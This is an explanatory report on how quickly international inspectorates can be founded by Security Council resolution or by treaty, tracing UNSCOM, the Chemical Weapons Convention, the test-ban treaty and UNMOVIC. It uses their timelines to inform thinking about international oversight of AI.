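# How quickly an international oversight body can be founded, by Security Council resolution or by treaty

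## The two routes and how to time them

An international inspectorate is an organisation whose staff enter sites in other countries to check whether governments are keeping to limits on weapons or other dangerous technology. There are two established ways to found one. The United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security, can create an inspectorate by a vote. States can also negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty that sets up an organisation to do the work. The routes differ in who has to agree and in what order, so they take different amounts of time. Speed matters for international oversight of a technology that changes as fast as artificial intelligence (AI).

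Three cases show the range. The Council founded the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the Gulf War of 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons worldwide, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear test explosions and provides for inspectors, who have not yet had a mandate. The figures usually given for these cases are, respectively, ten weeks, seventeen years, and thirty years without a result. All three are accurate, but they cover different parts of different processes.

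### By vote of the Security Council

The Council needs no founding conference. *Chapter V* of the UN Charter, which governs the Council, requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times so that the Council can meet whenever it has to. Five members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten are elected for two-year terms. Any UN member state can bring a dispute to the Council, and so can the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff.

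One Council member, known as the penholder, then writes a text. According to the United Nations' *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted?*, the penholder emails a "zero draft" to the other members, collects their comments, negotiates the disputed wording and circulates a final version, known as the draft "in blue". A vote usually follows within 24 hours. France, the United Kingdom and the United States write most drafts, and they have often settled the text with China and Russia before the elected members see it.

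How long this lasts depends mainly on how far apart the members are. *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026), by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, gives roughly two to three weeks from zero draft to vote for a typical renewal of a peacekeeping mandate or sanctions regime. The quickest recorded example may be Resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to PassBlue's *The Masterminds Behind Security Council Resolutions* (2013), a French diplomat wrote it in 45 minutes and the Council passed it the day after the attacks. But that text created no organ and needed no staff. At the slow end, Security Council Report describes five elected members spending several months on a 2016 resolution about protecting health care in war. Two to three weeks is probably optimistic for a new body unless a crisis creates a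 deadline, because a founding resolution, unlike a renewal, has no expiry date to push members towards a vote.

Under Article 27 of the Charter, a decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes out of fifteen, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any permanent member can therefore veto a draft by voting against it, but an abstention does not block it. The Council settled on that reading in its first years, and The Procedure of the UN Security Council records that the International Court of Justice endorsed it in 1971. The practice saves a good deal of time because a reluctant permanent member can abstain, and nobody has to persuade it to vote in favour.

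Nothing comparable helps when a permanent member is determined to refuse. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* describes "hidden" vetoes, where sponsors never table a draft because they expect a veto. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain on some Council decisions about peaceful settlement, but not on decisions under Chapter VII, the Charter's chapter on enforcement. A permanent member can therefore veto an inspectorate that would inspect its own territory. The Council route tends to take weeks or to fail for as long as a permanent member objects, and more drafting time does not reliably overcome the objection.

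Chapter VII allows the Council to impose inspections on a state that has not agreed to them. Under Article 39, in the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then lets it decide on measures short of armed force, and Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions. No parliament has to approve, and no court has to establish the facts first, because the determination is political. According to the Security Council Report handbook, the Council has stretched "threat to the peace" over the years to cover terrorism, pandemics and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. States must comply with what the Council "decides", but what it "calls upon" them to do is only a recommendation.

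The Council's power to create the body itself comes from Article 29, which lets it establish whatever subsidiary organs it finds necessary. The United Nations' *Subsidiary Organs* lists those it has created, including sanctions committees, investigative commissions, criminal tribunals and peacekeeping operations.

Any permanent member can veto a Security Council resolution creating an inspectorate with binding powers, because a Chapter VII decision is substantive. Procedural votes are free of the veto, and in 1949 the General Assembly recommended treating the creation of subsidiary organs as procedural, but the Council did not act on the recommendation. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Is the process for recommending an SG a "procedural" or a "substantive" question?*, trace the early disputes over which matters were procedural, in which a permanent member could first veto the claim that a matter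 was procedural and then veto the matter itself. These disputes died down once practice had settled.

### By treaty

A treaty requires action by more parties than a resolution does. It begins with a negotiating mandate, in which a group of states agrees to hold talks on a particular subject in a particular forum. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties were both negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so a single member can hold up both the mandate and the text. Once the negotiators agree on a text, the treaty opens for signature. By signing, a government shows that it means to join, but for a treaty of this kind signature alone does not oblige it to admit inspectors.

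Ratification is a state's final agreement to be bound by a treaty. Governments usually need approval at home first, often from a legislature, and many have to pass new laws before they can comply. The treaty becomes binding only when it meets the conditions in its entry-into-force clause, which may require a certain number of ratifications or those of particular states. The CTBT requires ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2. A named state can therefore block a treaty by doing nothing, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council does not block a resolution by abstaining.

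The new organisation can send inspectors under the treaty only after the treaty enters into force. It also needs a budget, trained staff and, in most designs, declarations from the member states of what they hold and where.

Ratification can take twenty months or more, even when it creates no new body and changes only a few words of a treaty that every member has already joined. The UN Charter once required seven votes out of eleven for a Security Council decision, and now requires nine out of fifteen. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly adopted the amendments behind this change on 17 December 1963, and they came into force on 31 August 1965, twenty months later. Two further Charter amendments took twenty-one months and almost thirty months.

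Article 43, in Chapter VII, is a worse example. It provides for states to put armed forces at the Council's disposal through agreements "subject to ratification", which were to be negotiated "as soon as possible". No state has ever concluded one. By contrast, the Council can impose sanctions, which don't need ratification, on the day it votes.

### Four milestones

Comparing the routes requires the same points on each. Four will do.

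The *formal start* is the opening of formal treaty talks or, for the Council, the event that put the matter before it. *Legal existence* is the day the body's mandate takes effect, either by resolution or when a treaty enters into force. *First inspection* is the day its inspectors first examine a site under that mandate. *Full operation* is when the body does all of its planned routine work, including long-term monitoring.

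| | Formal start | Legal existence | First inspection | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | 28 February 1991 | 3 April 1991 | 9 June 1991 | After 26 November 1993 |
| CWC | 1980 | 29 April 1997 | About June 1997 | About April 1999, on the treaty's timetable |
| CTBT | January 1994 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

Some of these entries involve a judgement. For UNSCOM, the formal start is the end of the fighting, which put the terms of a ceasefire before the Council. Its legal existence dates from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), but a stricter reader could choose a date a few weeks later, because the resolution gave the Secretary-General 45 days to submit a plan for forming the Commission rather than setting it up immediately. The last UNSCOM entry is a lower bound. The United Nations chronology of the inspections shows that the Council approved plans for long-term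 monitoring in October 1991 and that Iraq accepted them only on 26 November 1993.

The CWC dates in the first two columns come from the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. Those in the other two columns are inferences from the treaty's deadlines. States had thirty days after entry into force to declare their weapons and facilities, so routine inspections should have begun around the start of June 1997. The founding members had two years to start destroying their most dangerous stocks, so the inspectors should have been doing every main kind of work by the spring of 1999.

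Which route is faster depends on the milestones compared. UNSCOM took fourteen weeks from formal start to first inspection, while the CWC took about seventeen years. From legal existence to first inspection, however, UNSCOM took 67 days and the CWC only about five weeks, helped by a temporary preparatory commission that had been getting the organisation ready while states ratified. The treaty was also faster from legal existence to full operation, taking about two years on paper against more than two years and seven months for UNSCOM. The resolution's lead therefore comes entirely from the interval between formal start and legal existence. The test ban treaty is still in that interval, with no date for entering into force, though its monitoring stations have been running for years.

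The CWC took about twelve years to negotiate, from the start of talks in 1980 to the finished text on 3 September 1992. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, four years and eight months after the text was finished and four years and three months after it opened for signature. The usual shorthand, "twelve years and then five", therefore overstates the wait by at least four months. That is a small error in a total of about seventeen years, but four months is longer than UNSCOM needed to get from the end of the fighting to its first inspection.

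### What a war had already settled

Comparing UNSCOM with a treaty can mislead, mainly because only the treaty's total includes the time states spent reaching agreement. The Council had been dealing with the dispute since Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and Resolution 687 opens by listing thirteen earlier resolutions on it. A military coalition had driven Iraq out by 28 February 1991. Counted from the invasion, the first inspection came after ten months rather than fourteen weeks.

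No one had to negotiate Iraq's consent in the ordinary sense either, because the formal ceasefire depended on Iraq accepting the terms, which it did three days after the vote. The Council was unusually united. Twelve members voted in favour, Ecuador and Yemen abstained, and only Cuba, an elected member without a veto, voted against. UNSCOM also had a single country to inspect, while the CWC now covers 193 states and their chemical industries.

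In the preamble to the same resolution, the Council stressed the importance of "an early conclusion" to the chemical weapons talks in Geneva. The Council could create an inspectorate for one defeated state that day, but it could only encourage the negotiators working on the general ban, who took another seventeen months to finish.

A fairer comparison starts from the day the necessary states had agreed on a text, which was 3 April 1991 for UNSCOM and 3 September 1992 for the CWC. UNSCOM's first inspection came 67 days later, and the first under the CWC came after about four years and nine months. This comparison excludes the CWC's twelve years of negotiation, which a different legal form would not obviously have shortened. Most of the treaty's remaining delay was the wait for ratification and entry into force, a stage that the Council route does not have.

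A second bias is harder to correct, because failed Council proposals are harder to find than stalled treaties. A stalled treaty has a signature date from which its delay can be measured. If the threat of a veto stops a Council inspectorate before a vote, there may be no record of the proposal. Security Council Report finds a record of these hidden vetoes only where the draft had been circulated as a Council document. Averaging only the bodies the Council did create would therefore make its route look faster and more dependable than it is.

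## From ceasefire to first inspection in Iraq, 1991

The fighting in the Gulf ended on 28 February 1991, and the Security Council passed Resolution 687 thirty-four days later. Robert Gallucci, an American official then teaching at the National War College in Washington, helped to write it. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Robert Gallucci* (1998), he recalls that the drafters worked in Washington and exchanged drafts with the American ambassador at the UN while negotiating the wording with the French, the British and others. Thirty-four days is longer than the two to three weeks a routine renewal usually takes, but this resolution has 34 paragraphs. Besides disarming Iraq, it guarantees a border, sets up a compensation fund and revises an embargo.

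The nuclear inspections went not to UNSCOM but to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an established organisation in Vienna that checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Counted from the vote, the main events were these:

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 April 1991 | The Council passes Resolution 687 by 12 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions |
| 3 | 6 April 1991 | Iraq accepts the resolution |
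| 15 | 18 April 1991 | Iraq makes its first declaration of weapons |
| 41 | 14 May 1991 | An agreement on the inspectors' rights and immunities takes effect |
| 42 | 15 May 1991 | The IAEA begins the first nuclear inspection |
| 44 | 17 May 1991 | The Secretary-General submits his plan for the work |
| 67 | 9 June 1991 | UNSCOM begins its first chemical inspection |
| 75 | 17 June 1991 | The Council passes Resolution 699 |
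| 88 | 30 June 1991 | UNSCOM begins its first missile inspection |
| 191 | 11 October 1991 | The Council approves the long-term monitoring plans in Resolution 715 |
| 968 | 26 November 1993 | Iraq accepts Resolution 715 |
| 1,283 | 7 October 1994 | The Secretary-General reports that monitoring is "provisionally operational" |

Most of these dates come from the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work. The first nuclear inspection is usually dated to 15 May, but UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, gives only the month.

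### The timetable in the resolution

The UN Security Council wrote deadlines into the resolution, and most of them ran from the day of the vote. Iraq had 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its banned weapons. The Secretary-General had 45 days to submit a plan for forming UNSCOM and disposing of the weapons, and the head of the IAEA had the same time to submit a nuclear plan. Once the Council approved the plans, they had to be carried out within 45 days. Separate plans for long-term monitoring of Iraq were due by day 120.

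The length of each period seems to reflect how familiar the task was. The same resolution gave the Secretary-General only three days to plan an observer unit for the Iraq-Kuwait border. The UN had been sending out such missions since the 1940s, but nobody had run an inspectorate like UNSCOM before.

The 15-day limit gave the inspectors a list to start from but did little to make it accurate. Iraq handed in its first declaration on day 15, the deadline. It listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and said that Iraq had no biological weapons programme. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the Iraq war of 2003, records a further declaration on 28 April. Iraq submitted revisions on 16 May, but in August the Council was still demanding a full account. Iraq produced what it called its "full, final and complete" disclosures only in May and June 1992, more than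 a year after the deadline. The United Nations chronology shows that it did not admit to an offensive biological weapons programme until July 1995.

The Secretary-General submitted his plan on day 44, one day early. The plan included forming UNSCOM within 45 days of the Council's approval, which came only on 17 June, in Resolution 699. On a literal reading, UNSCOM did not have to exist until 1 August, day 120. But the Secretary-General had started forming it in April, and its inspectors reached their first site eight days before the Council passed Resolution 699. Overlapping the stages saved up to 53 days. The ceasefire resolution allowed this because it also called for "immediate on-site inspection".

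The 45 days for carrying out the plan, counted from Resolution 699, also ended on 1 August. By then Iraq should have handed over all its chemical and biological weapons and destroyed its banned missiles under supervision. But UNSCOM only began destroying large quantities of chemical weapons in July 1992 and completed most of that work in June 1994, nearly three years late. The mandate survived the missed deadline because Resolution 699 confirmed that UNSCOM and the IAEA had continuing authority to do the work. Without that confirmation, Iraq could have argued that their powers had lapsed.

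Day 120 was also the deadline for submitting the long-term monitoring plans. The Council approved revised versions on day 191. Until then, the Council and UN staff had kept fairly close to the timetable when the next step was a document or a vote.

### Starting with four people

The Secretary-General appointed Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, as UNSCOM's executive chairman. The Iraq Inquiry dates his appointment to 15 April and his first day of work to 24 April. UNMOVIC says only that the Secretary-General had appointed Ekéus, Gallucci as his deputy and 19 other members "by May 1991". If the Inquiry's dates are right, UNSCOM's first inspection began 46 days after Ekéus started work.

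Deciding what kind of body it was took up a good part of that time. Gallucci told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that neither the drafters of the resolution nor the UN's disarmament staff had a clear picture of a "special commission". The UN staff had in mind a panel with members from every region. Gallucci thought this might do for overseers but not for people who had to find and destroy weapons in a country that had just been at war. The eventual structure included both a commission of 21 diplomats and experts and a small executive office in New York that planned the inspections with them.

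When Ekéus and Gallucci first visited their offices, they found one secretary and one official from the disarmament department. A journalist rang that day to ask when the first mission would leave for Iraq. The UN had wanted to house UNSCOM five or six blocks from its headquarters, and the two men had to argue for space in the main building. They also asked for a lawyer, since they had to start drafting agreements at once. The UN's legal office refused and offered instead to queue their requests with its other work, so they hired a retired UN legal adviser.

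Gallucci had expected Washington to take over the practical side. The Pentagon replied that it had done its share by fighting the war, and had neither a budget for this nor any intention of doing it. UNSCOM therefore had to find what it needed piece by piece. It chartered a Romanian aircraft to reach Iraq. Coalition aircraft had bombed most of the sites UNSCOM wanted to inspect, so it needed experts in unexploded bombs, and it got them from private firms and the German government. The firms would not send anyone without insurance, which UNSCOM had to buy on the private market.

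Most of the inspectors were on loan from their governments, which usually went on paying their salaries while UNSCOM paid for travel and daily expenses. This avoided a normal UN recruitment round and brought in people who already knew the subject. According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM found its inspectors mainly in leading defence laboratories and among the national experts who advised delegations at the chemical weapons talks in Geneva. No more than a dozen officers and experts worked at UNSCOM's headquarters in the first months.

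Teams also trained only briefly, gathering in Bahrain for a few days to a week before flying to Iraq. UNSCOM had generic inspection plans, but the first teams worked out the detailed procedures on site, and later teams used these as templates. In the summer of 1991, UNSCOM opened a permanent field office in Bahrain with secure rooms and two aircraft. Gallucci describes inspectors on early missions riding in Iraqi buses and using two copies of the same cheap novel to send coded messages. By September a team had its own vehicles and enough food and water to hold out for a week.

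Governments supplied most of the specialised equipment, often with the people to operate it. They lent instruments for detecting chemical agents, analysed samples in national laboratories and flew surveillance aircraft, and two shared satellite images. UNMOVIC attributes the quick start of inspections to the early arrival of this help. But American intelligence agencies, which had the best information on where to look, gave UNSCOM almost nothing at first, and Gallucci estimated that they took two or three months to change their minds. The first inspections went ahead regardless and concentrated on sites that Iraq had declared.

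UNSCOM saved time in 1991 by borrowing staff, but lost some of it later. Staff on loan stayed for a few months to a year, and most inspectors took part in only one or two inspections. By 1993 UNSCOM had found that it needed people to stay longer, because they had to know the history of Iraq's programmes to judge Iraq's statements. The programme that Iraq had hidden best turned out to be biological weapons. Charles Duelfer, an American official who became deputy chairman in 1993, says in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that UNSCOM had no full-time biologist until 1994, which he calls a big oversight.

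### Working without a budget

UNSCOM began work without a regular budget. The General Assembly normally divides the cost of UN activities among the members, but the Council never referred UNSCOM's financing to it. The Secretary-General proposed charging all member states, but UNMOVIC records that some did not support this. The Council instead decided that Iraq was liable for the full cost and offered to let it sell oil, with part of the proceeds going to the inspectors. Iraq did not accept such an offer until 1996.

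In the meantime, UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations from governments. Ekéus (1991), in *Letter dated 4 December 1991 from the Executive Chairman*, thanked Kuwait for $1 million and Saudi Arabia for a further contribution, which had kept the work going that autumn, and warned that the shortage of money would become critical early in 1992. Gallucci recalled a budget of around $10 million or $11 million and repeated warnings that missions would stop in six weeks, but he told his interviewer that the lack of money had not delayed UNSCOM.

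Gallucci attributed this partly to Iraq's behaviour. In June 1991, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. The incident made headlines, and he thought it made governments more willing to give money and the United States more willing to share intelligence. This is one participant's explanation, but it fits the timing of the help. It also suggests that a body that depends on voluntary funds may need a visible confrontation to keep receiving them, which is hard to plan for.

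Doing without a regular budget probably saved time at the start, since no one had to wait for states to agree on their shares. But the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General* (1994) describes the constant search for contributions as a burden on UNSCOM's managers that took resources away from operations. By then the shortage of money had come "very close to delaying" the purchase of monitoring equipment, and funds were due to run out at the end of the year.

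### What made ten weeks possible

The order in which inspections began roughly indicates how much existing expertise mattered. The first nuclear inspection began on day 42, the first chemical inspection on day 67 and the first missile inspection on day 88. The first biological team was in Iraq by 2 August (day 121).

The IAEA already had inspectors and procedures, and it had carried out routine inspections in Iraq before the war. No organisation inspected chemical weapons in 1991, but several governments had held trial inspections to prepare for the treaty under negotiation in Geneva. The UN had also sent missions between 1984 and 1988 to investigate the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War. Inspectors of missiles and biological weapons had no international inspection system to copy. UNMOVIC points out that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 does not provide for one.

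Inspectors thus arrived earlier in the better-prepared fields, but preparation was not the only cause. Gallucci was particularly keen to get the nuclear teams in first, and Iraq had declared no biological sites. The IAEA also relied on UNSCOM for support. The 25 days between the first nuclear and chemical inspections are therefore only a loose estimate of the head start that an existing organisation provided. Still, UNSCOM achieved this short gap as a new body working in the same country under the same resolution, so most of its speed must have come from something other than having an organisation already in place.

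Many of the borrowed experts had learned their subject at the negotiations for a chemical weapons treaty, and so had Ekéus. The Iraq Inquiry notes that he was Sweden's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament from 1978 to 1983 and took part in the chemical weapons negotiations. Gallucci recalled that Ekéus knew the field well, as a diplomat, and was extremely well connected in it. UNSCOM's 67 days therefore exclude years of preparation that others had done for another purpose. A Council inspectorate in a field with no earlier negotiations would have had fewer people to call on and no trial inspections to learn from.

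UNSCOM later lost two of its commissioners to the temporary secretariat preparing the OPCW. It reported in June 1993 that John Gee had left to direct verification there and that Ron Manley had resigned to join him. At the time UNSCOM had 32 staff in New York, 25 in Bahrain and 83 in Baghdad. The two inspectorates were drawing on the same small group of specialists, so either could have slowed the other down.

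Iraq's defeat mattered more than any of this, at least for the first inspection. One of UNSCOM's first tasks was to draft an agreement on the inspectors' rights. It allowed inspectors to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, including to undeclared sites, and to copy records, interview people, photograph from the air and take samples out of the country. Iraq accepted all this by day 41. A government that had not just lost a war would probably have bargained over each of these powers. The nuclear team began work the day after the agreement took effect, so the agreement appears to have been the last obstacle for that team.

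The Council had also imposed an embargo within days of the invasion of Kuwait, so in April 1991 it only had to change the conditions for lifting it. Under Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed the required disarmament, which gave Iraq a reason to finish quickly. That incentive may have been weak. Duelfer, who talked regularly with Iraqi diplomats, told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that they questioned whether the United States would ever allow the embargo to be lifted, even if Iraq complied. Iraq also refused for a time to accept long-term monitoring, even though the embargo was in force throughout.

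The Council's unity also helped, but in Duelfer's view it broke down after April 1991 as members pursued different aims. If he is right, UNSCOM had the most support in the months when it worked fastest, and less support when it had to set up the slower part of its job.

### Why monitoring took until late 1994

UNSCOM's mandate was to find and destroy Iraq's existing weapons and to make sure that Iraq did not build new ones. The second task meant watching civilian factories and laboratories with equipment that could also be used to make weapons. The monitoring plan called for a list of all such equipment, regular visits, cameras and tags, and eventually reports on relevant goods entering the country.

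Monitoring Iraq's industry depended more on information from Iraq than the first inspections had. Even with an incomplete declaration, inspectors could visit a bombed weapons plant and count what they found. To monitor an industry, they needed to know which machines each site had and what each machine was for, and the quickest way to learn that was from Iraq. Resolution 715 was binding, but Iraq called the monitoring plans unlawful and refused to comply.

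A special mission to Baghdad early in 1992 came back with the same answer. In the summer of 1993 Iraq was still refusing to let UNSCOM install cameras at two missile test stands, and gave way after a warning from the Council. Until its formal acceptance on 26 November 1993, Iraq made none of the declarations that the plans required. The UN report of October 1994 concedes that, although UNSCOM had done a good deal of preparation, it had been in no position to start. (Duelfer gives the date of acceptance as 23 November, but the UN's own documents agree on 26 November.)

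Other disputes caused shorter delays, such as when Iraq kept UNSCOM's helicopters out for three months in 1991. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed more than 24,000 undeclared chemical munitions and 92 missiles, by UNMOVIC's count. UNMOVIC considers this secret destruction, which happened across all the weapons programmes, a major cause of delay. The destruction also held up monitoring indirectly, because UNSCOM needed an accurate account of the past programmes to know what to monitor.

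Once Iraq accepted the plans, UNSCOM added staff in New York and switched most of its resources to monitoring. It had carried out 44 inspections in the 30 months to November 1993. In the next ten months it carried out or started another 29, about twice the earlier rate, and all but five of these were directly concerned with setting up the monitoring system.

Twenty-seven teams surveyed sites to decide which ones needed monitoring and how. UNSCOM set out to use their findings to write a monitoring protocol for each site, about 155 in all, of which some 30 dealt with missiles, 50 with chemicals and 75 with biology. In June 1994 one team tagged more than 1,300 permitted missiles so that nobody could extend their range unnoticed, and in July another installed over 50 cameras. UNSCOM also needed a monitoring centre in Baghdad, and Iraq did the building work, which according to the UN report sped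 the project up considerably. Some of the expertise required was new to UNSCOM, so it hired specialists from private industry where governments had nobody suitable to lend.

The first resident missile inspectors started work in Baghdad on 17 August 1994, and the chemical team followed on 2 October. Five days later the Secretary-General described the system as "provisionally operational", meaning that testing could begin. No resident biological team had arrived yet. UNSCOM had finished the missile protocols but was still writing many of the chemical ones, and it lacked some of the information for the biological ones. It had installed four chemical air samplers and planned 20 more. It expected to install the remaining equipment and fully staff the centre by the end of the year.

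Duelfer thought even "provisionally" overstated the system's readiness. He told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that it was "far from being operational" that October, and that Iraq, which wanted the embargo lifted, had been pressing very hard for UNSCOM to declare it ready. The missing parts listed in the Secretary-General's own report support Duelfer on biology and, to some extent, on chemicals. The official description looks fair for missiles, which involved fewer sites.

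The end of 1994 is therefore the earliest reasonable date for full operation, about three years and nine months after Resolution 687. A strict definition would put it no earlier than 27 March 1996, when the Council approved the monitoring plan's system for reporting sales of sensitive goods to Iraq. UNSCOM needed that system less while the embargo was in force, so its absence probably matters little.

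Resolution 687 and the Secretary-General's report of October 1994 were 1,283 days apart. The opening inspections and the writing and approval of the monitoring plan took the first 191 days. Iraq then refused to accept the plan for 777 days, about three-fifths of the total, and building the monitoring system took the remaining 315. If Iraq had agreed in October 1991 and building the system had taken just as long, monitoring would have reached the same provisional stage around August 1992, less than 17 months after the vote. It would probably have taken a little longer, because UNSCOM used the years of waiting to prepare and to learn about Iraq's industry, and would have had to do some of that work after Iraq agreed.

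## Why other Council-created bodies took longer

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM, reached its first site 1,076 days after the vote that created it, compared with 67 days for UNSCOM. It took longer even though it had most of what UNSCOM had lacked in April 1991: a steady income from Iraqi oil sales, more than seven years of files, and agreements with Iraq on inspectors' rights, which it took over from UNSCOM.

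The Council has also created investigative teams and committees that oversee what states do, and most of them took longer than UNSCOM to deploy people. The table compares UNMOVIC with four of these bodies. The trigger is the event that put the matter before the Council, and choosing that event takes some judgement.

| Body | Trigger | Resolution | First work | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC (Iraq) | 16 December 1998: UNSCOM's inspectors leave Iraq | 1284, 17 December 1999 | 27 November 2002: first inspection | 29 June 2007, by Council vote |
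| Joint Investigative Mechanism (Syria) | 6 March 2015: the Council condemns the use of chlorine as a weapon | 2235, 7 August 2015 | 13 November 2015: fully operational | November 2017, after vetoes |
| UNITAD (Iraq) | August 2017: Iraq asks for help | 2379, 21 September 2017 | 20 August 2018: team begins work; March 2019: first exhumation | September 2024, at Iraq's wish |
| Counter-Terrorism Committee | 11 September 2001: attacks on the United States | 1373, 28 September 2001 | October 2001: first meeting; March 2005: first country visit, by consent | No end date |
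| 1540 Committee | 23 September 2003: the United States proposes a resolution | 1540, 28 April 2004 | June 2004: committee begins work; no right to inspect | Mandate runs to November 2032 |

### The year the Council spent on UNMOVIC

UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors on 16 December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, and American and British air strikes followed. At the end of January 1999 the Council set up a panel on disarmament under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, which reported on 27 March. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes the panel's finding that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned weapons programmes had gone. The panel still thought that inspectors should monitor Iraq to stop it rearming.

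The Council therefore had expert advice on a new inspectorate 101 days after the old one left. It took another 265 days to pass a resolution, and spent them mainly debating sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, France and Russia wanted to lift the economic sanctions in force since the Gulf War, while the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq first meet its disarmament obligations. Rolf Ekéus, who had run UNSCOM until 1997, said in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that the countries holding out had "hardly any problem with the weapons part".

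The compromise was to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time once Iraq had cooperated for 120 days, but this settled little. In the debate that day, France called the conditions ambiguous, and China's representative asked why Iraq would comply if it saw no prospect of relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). The vote was 11 to none, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining.

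Resolution 687 had also tied disarmament to sanctions, and the Council passed it within five weeks of the ceasefire. A resolution that covers several subjects can therefore pass quickly. Disagreement among permanent members about one of the other subjects delays it, because the Council cannot create the inspectorate until that disagreement ends.

### Approvals after the vote

The abstentions let Resolution 1284 pass, but the abstaining members could still delay the steps that followed. The resolution gave the Secretary-General 30 days to appoint an executive chairman, subject to the Council's approval. The chairman then had 45 days to submit an organisational plan, which the Council also had to approve.

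Secretary-General Kofi Annan nominated Ekéus on 17 January 2000, a day after the deadline. According to UNMOVIC's chronology, Russia rejected him the same day, and France and China asked for more consultations the next day. Annan reportedly considered 25 or 30 names. Ekéus told Arms Control Today that only one candidate had his own government's backing, because the job was so difficult that nobody wanted it. Ekéus himself had asked Annan not to nominate him.

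The Council approved Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, on 27 January, only ten days after the first nomination, but he could not start until 1 March, day 75. UNSCOM had begun inspecting by the same point in 1991. Blix submitted his plan in five weeks, and the Council approved it within another week, on 13 April, day 118.

Recruiting and training took longer than the approvals. UNSCOM had borrowed its experts and trained them only briefly. According to UNMOVIC's history, UNSCOM found it hard to show that these experts answered only to it. Iraq's suspicion that inspectors were doing other work helped end its cooperation in 1998. UNMOVIC therefore hired nearly all its people as UN staff, from as many countries as it could, and bought most of its equipment through the UN's purchasing system. Everyone it hired or put on its reserve list had to take its training course.

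UNMOVIC's first training course had 44 trainees and lasted a month, ending on 10 August 2000. According to its *Second quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000), UNMOVIC had 42 professional staff by the end of August and could begin preparatory work in Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report* says the draft put this more strongly, but the American, Russian, Chinese and French members of UNMOVIC's advisory board had Blix tone it down, apparently because an announcement of readiness would have forced a divided Council to take up Iraq again. RFE/RL (2000), citing the *Washington Post*, reported that more than half of the new inspectors went home.

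UNMOVIC nonetheless said on 31 August that it would send a team at once if Iraq accepted the resolution, and that it could already carry out some inspections. This suggests that a Council inspectorate with its own trained staff takes a little over eight months to become minimally ready, compared with ten weeks for UNSCOM, which used borrowed staff. Eight months may be an overestimate, because Iraq was refusing entry throughout and UNMOVIC therefore had little reason to rush.

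### Iraq's refusal

Ekéus expected Iraq to accept Resolution 1284 after some persuasion from Council members. As he recognized, Iraq disliked the offer to suspend sanctions rather than lift them, but it held out longer than he expected. In August 2000 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said that his country would receive nobody connected with the resolution. A year later, UNMOVIC's *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) described Iraq as still maintaining that it had met every requirement.

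Iraq changed its position on 16 September 2002, four days after President George W. Bush had addressed the General Assembly on Iraq and while the United States was openly considering an invasion. The timing suggests that the threat of force achieved what the resolution had not. The 1,076 days between the vote and the first inspection divide as follows:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
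| 17 December 1999 to 28 August 2000 | 255 | UNMOVIC appoints a chairman, recruits and trains; Iraq refuses entry |
| 28 August 2000 to 16 September 2002 | 749 | UNMOVIC is able to start work; Iraq refuses entry |
| 16 September to 8 November 2002 | 53 | Practical talks with Iraq; the Council negotiates a new resolution |
| 8 to 27 November 2002 | 19 | UNMOVIC moves in and begins inspections |

Iraq's refusal alone thus added about two years, and it overlapped with the eight months that UNMOVIC needed anyway. The Council was responsible for the year of delay before the vote, and its divisions also gave Iraq some reason to think that it could hold out without facing united opposition. Three permanent members had declined to vote for the resolution, and Russia told the meeting that letting it pass did not oblige Russia to go along with enforcing it by force.

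Once the politics were settled, UNMOVIC began inspecting within 19 days, helped by the staff it had already trained. The Council passed Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002. It gave Iraq seven days to confirm that it would comply, and required inspections to resume within 45 days. UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) describes what followed. An advance team of about 30 reached Baghdad on 18 November, and technicians began restoring UNSCOM's old premises. Eleven experts from headquarters arrived a week later and began inspecting on 27 November. UNMOVIC could call on a list of 267 experts it had trained in six courses while it waited.

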